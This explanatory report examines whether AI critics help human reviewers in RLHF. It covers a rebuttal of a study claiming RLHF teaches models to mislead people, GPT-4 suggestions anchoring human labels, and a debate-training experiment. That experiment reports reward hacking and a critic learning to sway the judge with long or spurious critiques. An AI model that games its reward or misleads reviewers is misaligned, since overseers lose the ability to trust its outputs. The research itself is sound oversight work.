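Later work casts doubt on how much this experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages in the reading task from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model under training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not check it because they did not see the passage.

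Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They found no reward hacking, which is when training raises a model's reward while its actual performance gets worse.

When the researchers kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and reward hacking still did not appear. Missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but it may not fully explain why the original model got worse.

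Their rebuttal is also limited, because they corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs. This could have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read, but the rebuttal does not test how much of the effect this explains. They also accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead people.

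*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they left the passage out to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The rebuttal is convincing about the size of the effect. A company training a model to answer questions about a text would normally let the model read it, so the 24-point increase is a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But nothing in the rebuttal contradicts the finding that people approved more wrong outputs from these models. The experiment still shows what can happen when the judge can't check the work. A contractor who can't tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar Python library is true is in a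 similar position.

### When the AI's suggestions become the answer key

An AI can also affect its own evaluation without further training if people use its suggestions when they write the reference answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people recruited online. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each excerpt could have more than one of 20 possible labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus".

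Five people labelled each excerpt without help. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as text or already highlighted in the form. A label counted as the group's answer if at least three of the five chose it.

Groups without help chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Groups that saw the suggestions chose 81–87%, depending on how the form presented them. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the form had already highlighted them. People who knew that the suggestions came from an AI still adopted most of them.

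Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people without help and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. In the same comparison, the score for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79, again with no change in the model's own labels.

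The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. People without help found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

The experiment had no independent answer key, so it can't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse. The task was subjective, people without suggestions often disagreed, and GPT-4's suggestions may have taught some people how to apply the labels. People with suggestions reported that they understood the task better, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others. Anyone who didn't know how the labels were made would see a 0.32 rise in GPT-4's score as progress.

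Assistance did not save time. People without help spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt. Those with GPT-4's suggestions spent between 66 and 79 seconds, but they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The same thing could happen when people review model outputs. If reviewers use a critic while they write reference answers, the critic will tend to score well against those answers. Other AI models may also score higher, because AI models tend to give similar answers. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 score of 0.62, higher than either model's score against the labels of unassisted people. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same saved model, so they may well fail to recognize the same bugs. A bug that ChatGPT writes and CriticGPT misses would then be absent from the reference answers too, unless a person found it independently.

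High agreement between reviewers wouldn't reveal this problem, because they would all have seen the same suggestions.

### The missing training comparison

The purpose of helping reviewers is to train better models, so the most informative experiment would compare the models that result. It could work as follows:

1. Reviewers judge a set of model outputs, and the researchers decide at random who gets a critic's help.
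2. The researchers train one copy of a model on the assisted judgements and another on the unassisted ones.
3. They test both copies on problems with reference answers that neither the reviewers nor the critic produced, such as automatic tests for programs.

A third copy, trained on an AI's judgements alone, would show whether the human reviewers added anything.

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal way to evaluate a critic would be to compare models trained with and without assisted feedback. They didn't do this because it would have been expensive. Instead, they assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would produce better training data and so a better model. They also said this might be false, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent biases in the labels could make RLHF work less well.

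A critic can cause this kind of harm even if it reduces the total number of mistakes. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 comparisons between a correct program and a faulty one. Without help, they choose the faulty program 20% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly across all kinds of program. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these choices still scores correct programs higher, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points.

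With a critic's help, reviewers are wrong on only 5% of 900 of these comparisons. In the other 100, the correct program uses a certain library, and the critic wrongly calls the library insecure. Reviewers believe it 80% of the time and choose the faulty program. The total number of mistakes falls from 200 to

(0.05 × 900) + (0.80 × 100) = 125

But if the reward model can recognise the library, it will learn to score correct programs that use it about 1.4 points below faulty programs that don't. The model being trained will then learn to avoid the library, even if that means writing a program that doesn't work. Counting only reviewers' mistakes would miss this problem, but testing the finished model could reveal it.

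No published experiment with human raters appears to have made this comparison since 2024. Several studies have carried out parts of it.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) shows how much training labels can affect a model's accuracy. The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, one on a medical benchmark's original labels and the other on recomputed labels, and tested both on 50 cases that physicians had labelled. Both copies started at 28% accuracy. Late in training, the copy trained on the recomputed labels reached 51.9%, compared with 38.4% for the other.

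The design is a good template for the missing experiment, because the two copies differed only in their labels and physicians supplied the test answers. But it compared old labels with corrected ones, not assisted reviewers with unassisted ones. The 13.5-point gap also amounts to only about seven of the 50 cases. The published confidence intervals extend less than two points on each side, which is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from testing so few cases.

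*RLTHF* (2025) compares models trained on different mixtures of human and AI preferences. Models trained on AI labels plus targeted human labels, 6–7% of the number needed to label everything by hand, did better than models trained entirely on human labels. However, another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged which answers were better. The result could partly reflect preferences shared by the AI labeller and the AI judge, so it needs checking against an independent answer key as much as the CriticGPT results do.

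The closest experiment to the missing one used an AI reviewer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve difficult mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdicts were the reward. The judge saw only the solution in one version of the training and also saw a critique of it in the other. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

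Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy held up for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was also slightly higher:

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
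| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This is the best evidence so far that a critic can improve the trained model as well as the review. Some of the difference in stability may have another cause, because the version with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only about half of each batch to improving solutions. Slower training could delay reward hacking by itself, but it would not so easily explain the higher peak.

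The experiment also produced a critic that learned to win the judge's votes instead of being right. The same model played solver and critic, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. If six of eight votes accepted a solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic could therefore gain by persuading the judge to reject a correct solution.

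In early trials, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques above a word limit, which they set between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. However, a critic sometimes needs more words than the limit allows to explain a subtle mistake.

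They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also made solutions more accurate, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. So training with a critic can improve the final model even as the critic becomes less honest.

People may respond to a critic differently from the AI judge. They might notice that it objects to everything, or they might get tired and accept its claims. CriticGPT also learned from contractors' ratings of whole critiques, not from a contest with the model it was reviewing. The mathematics result makes the missing experiment more promising, but we can't use it to predict how human reviewers would respond.

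### Evidence that companies use critics in training

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate" similar models into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers, and that it planned to scale up the work and put it into practice. OpenAI did not say how many ratings would involve a critic.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that there was no documented case of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. Critics that help human reviewers are one such protocol.

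The two statements can both be true. OpenAI may have carried out its plan without publishing the details, or may have dropped it. AI companies have commercial reasons not to disclose how they collect human feedback, so a lack of documentation is weak evidence that they don't use critics.

Bodkin and colleagues' claim is also a passing remark in a paper about whether researchers at AI companies understand the work that AI does for them. They don't describe a systematic search for counterexamples, so the claim is best read as the impression of people who follow the field.

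The automatic code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in 2025 checks code during the training of OpenAI's coding models. This is a documented use of an AI critic in training, but no human reviewer makes the final judgement, so whether it counts as AI-assisted human review depends on the definition.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of reward models trained on preferences from both people and AI. The guidelines for its human annotators covered the use of language models and, for some tasks, web search, so AI-assisted preference data has gone into reward models that other developers can use. This doesn't show whether the assistance made those reward models better, which would require a comparison with one trained on unassisted judgements.
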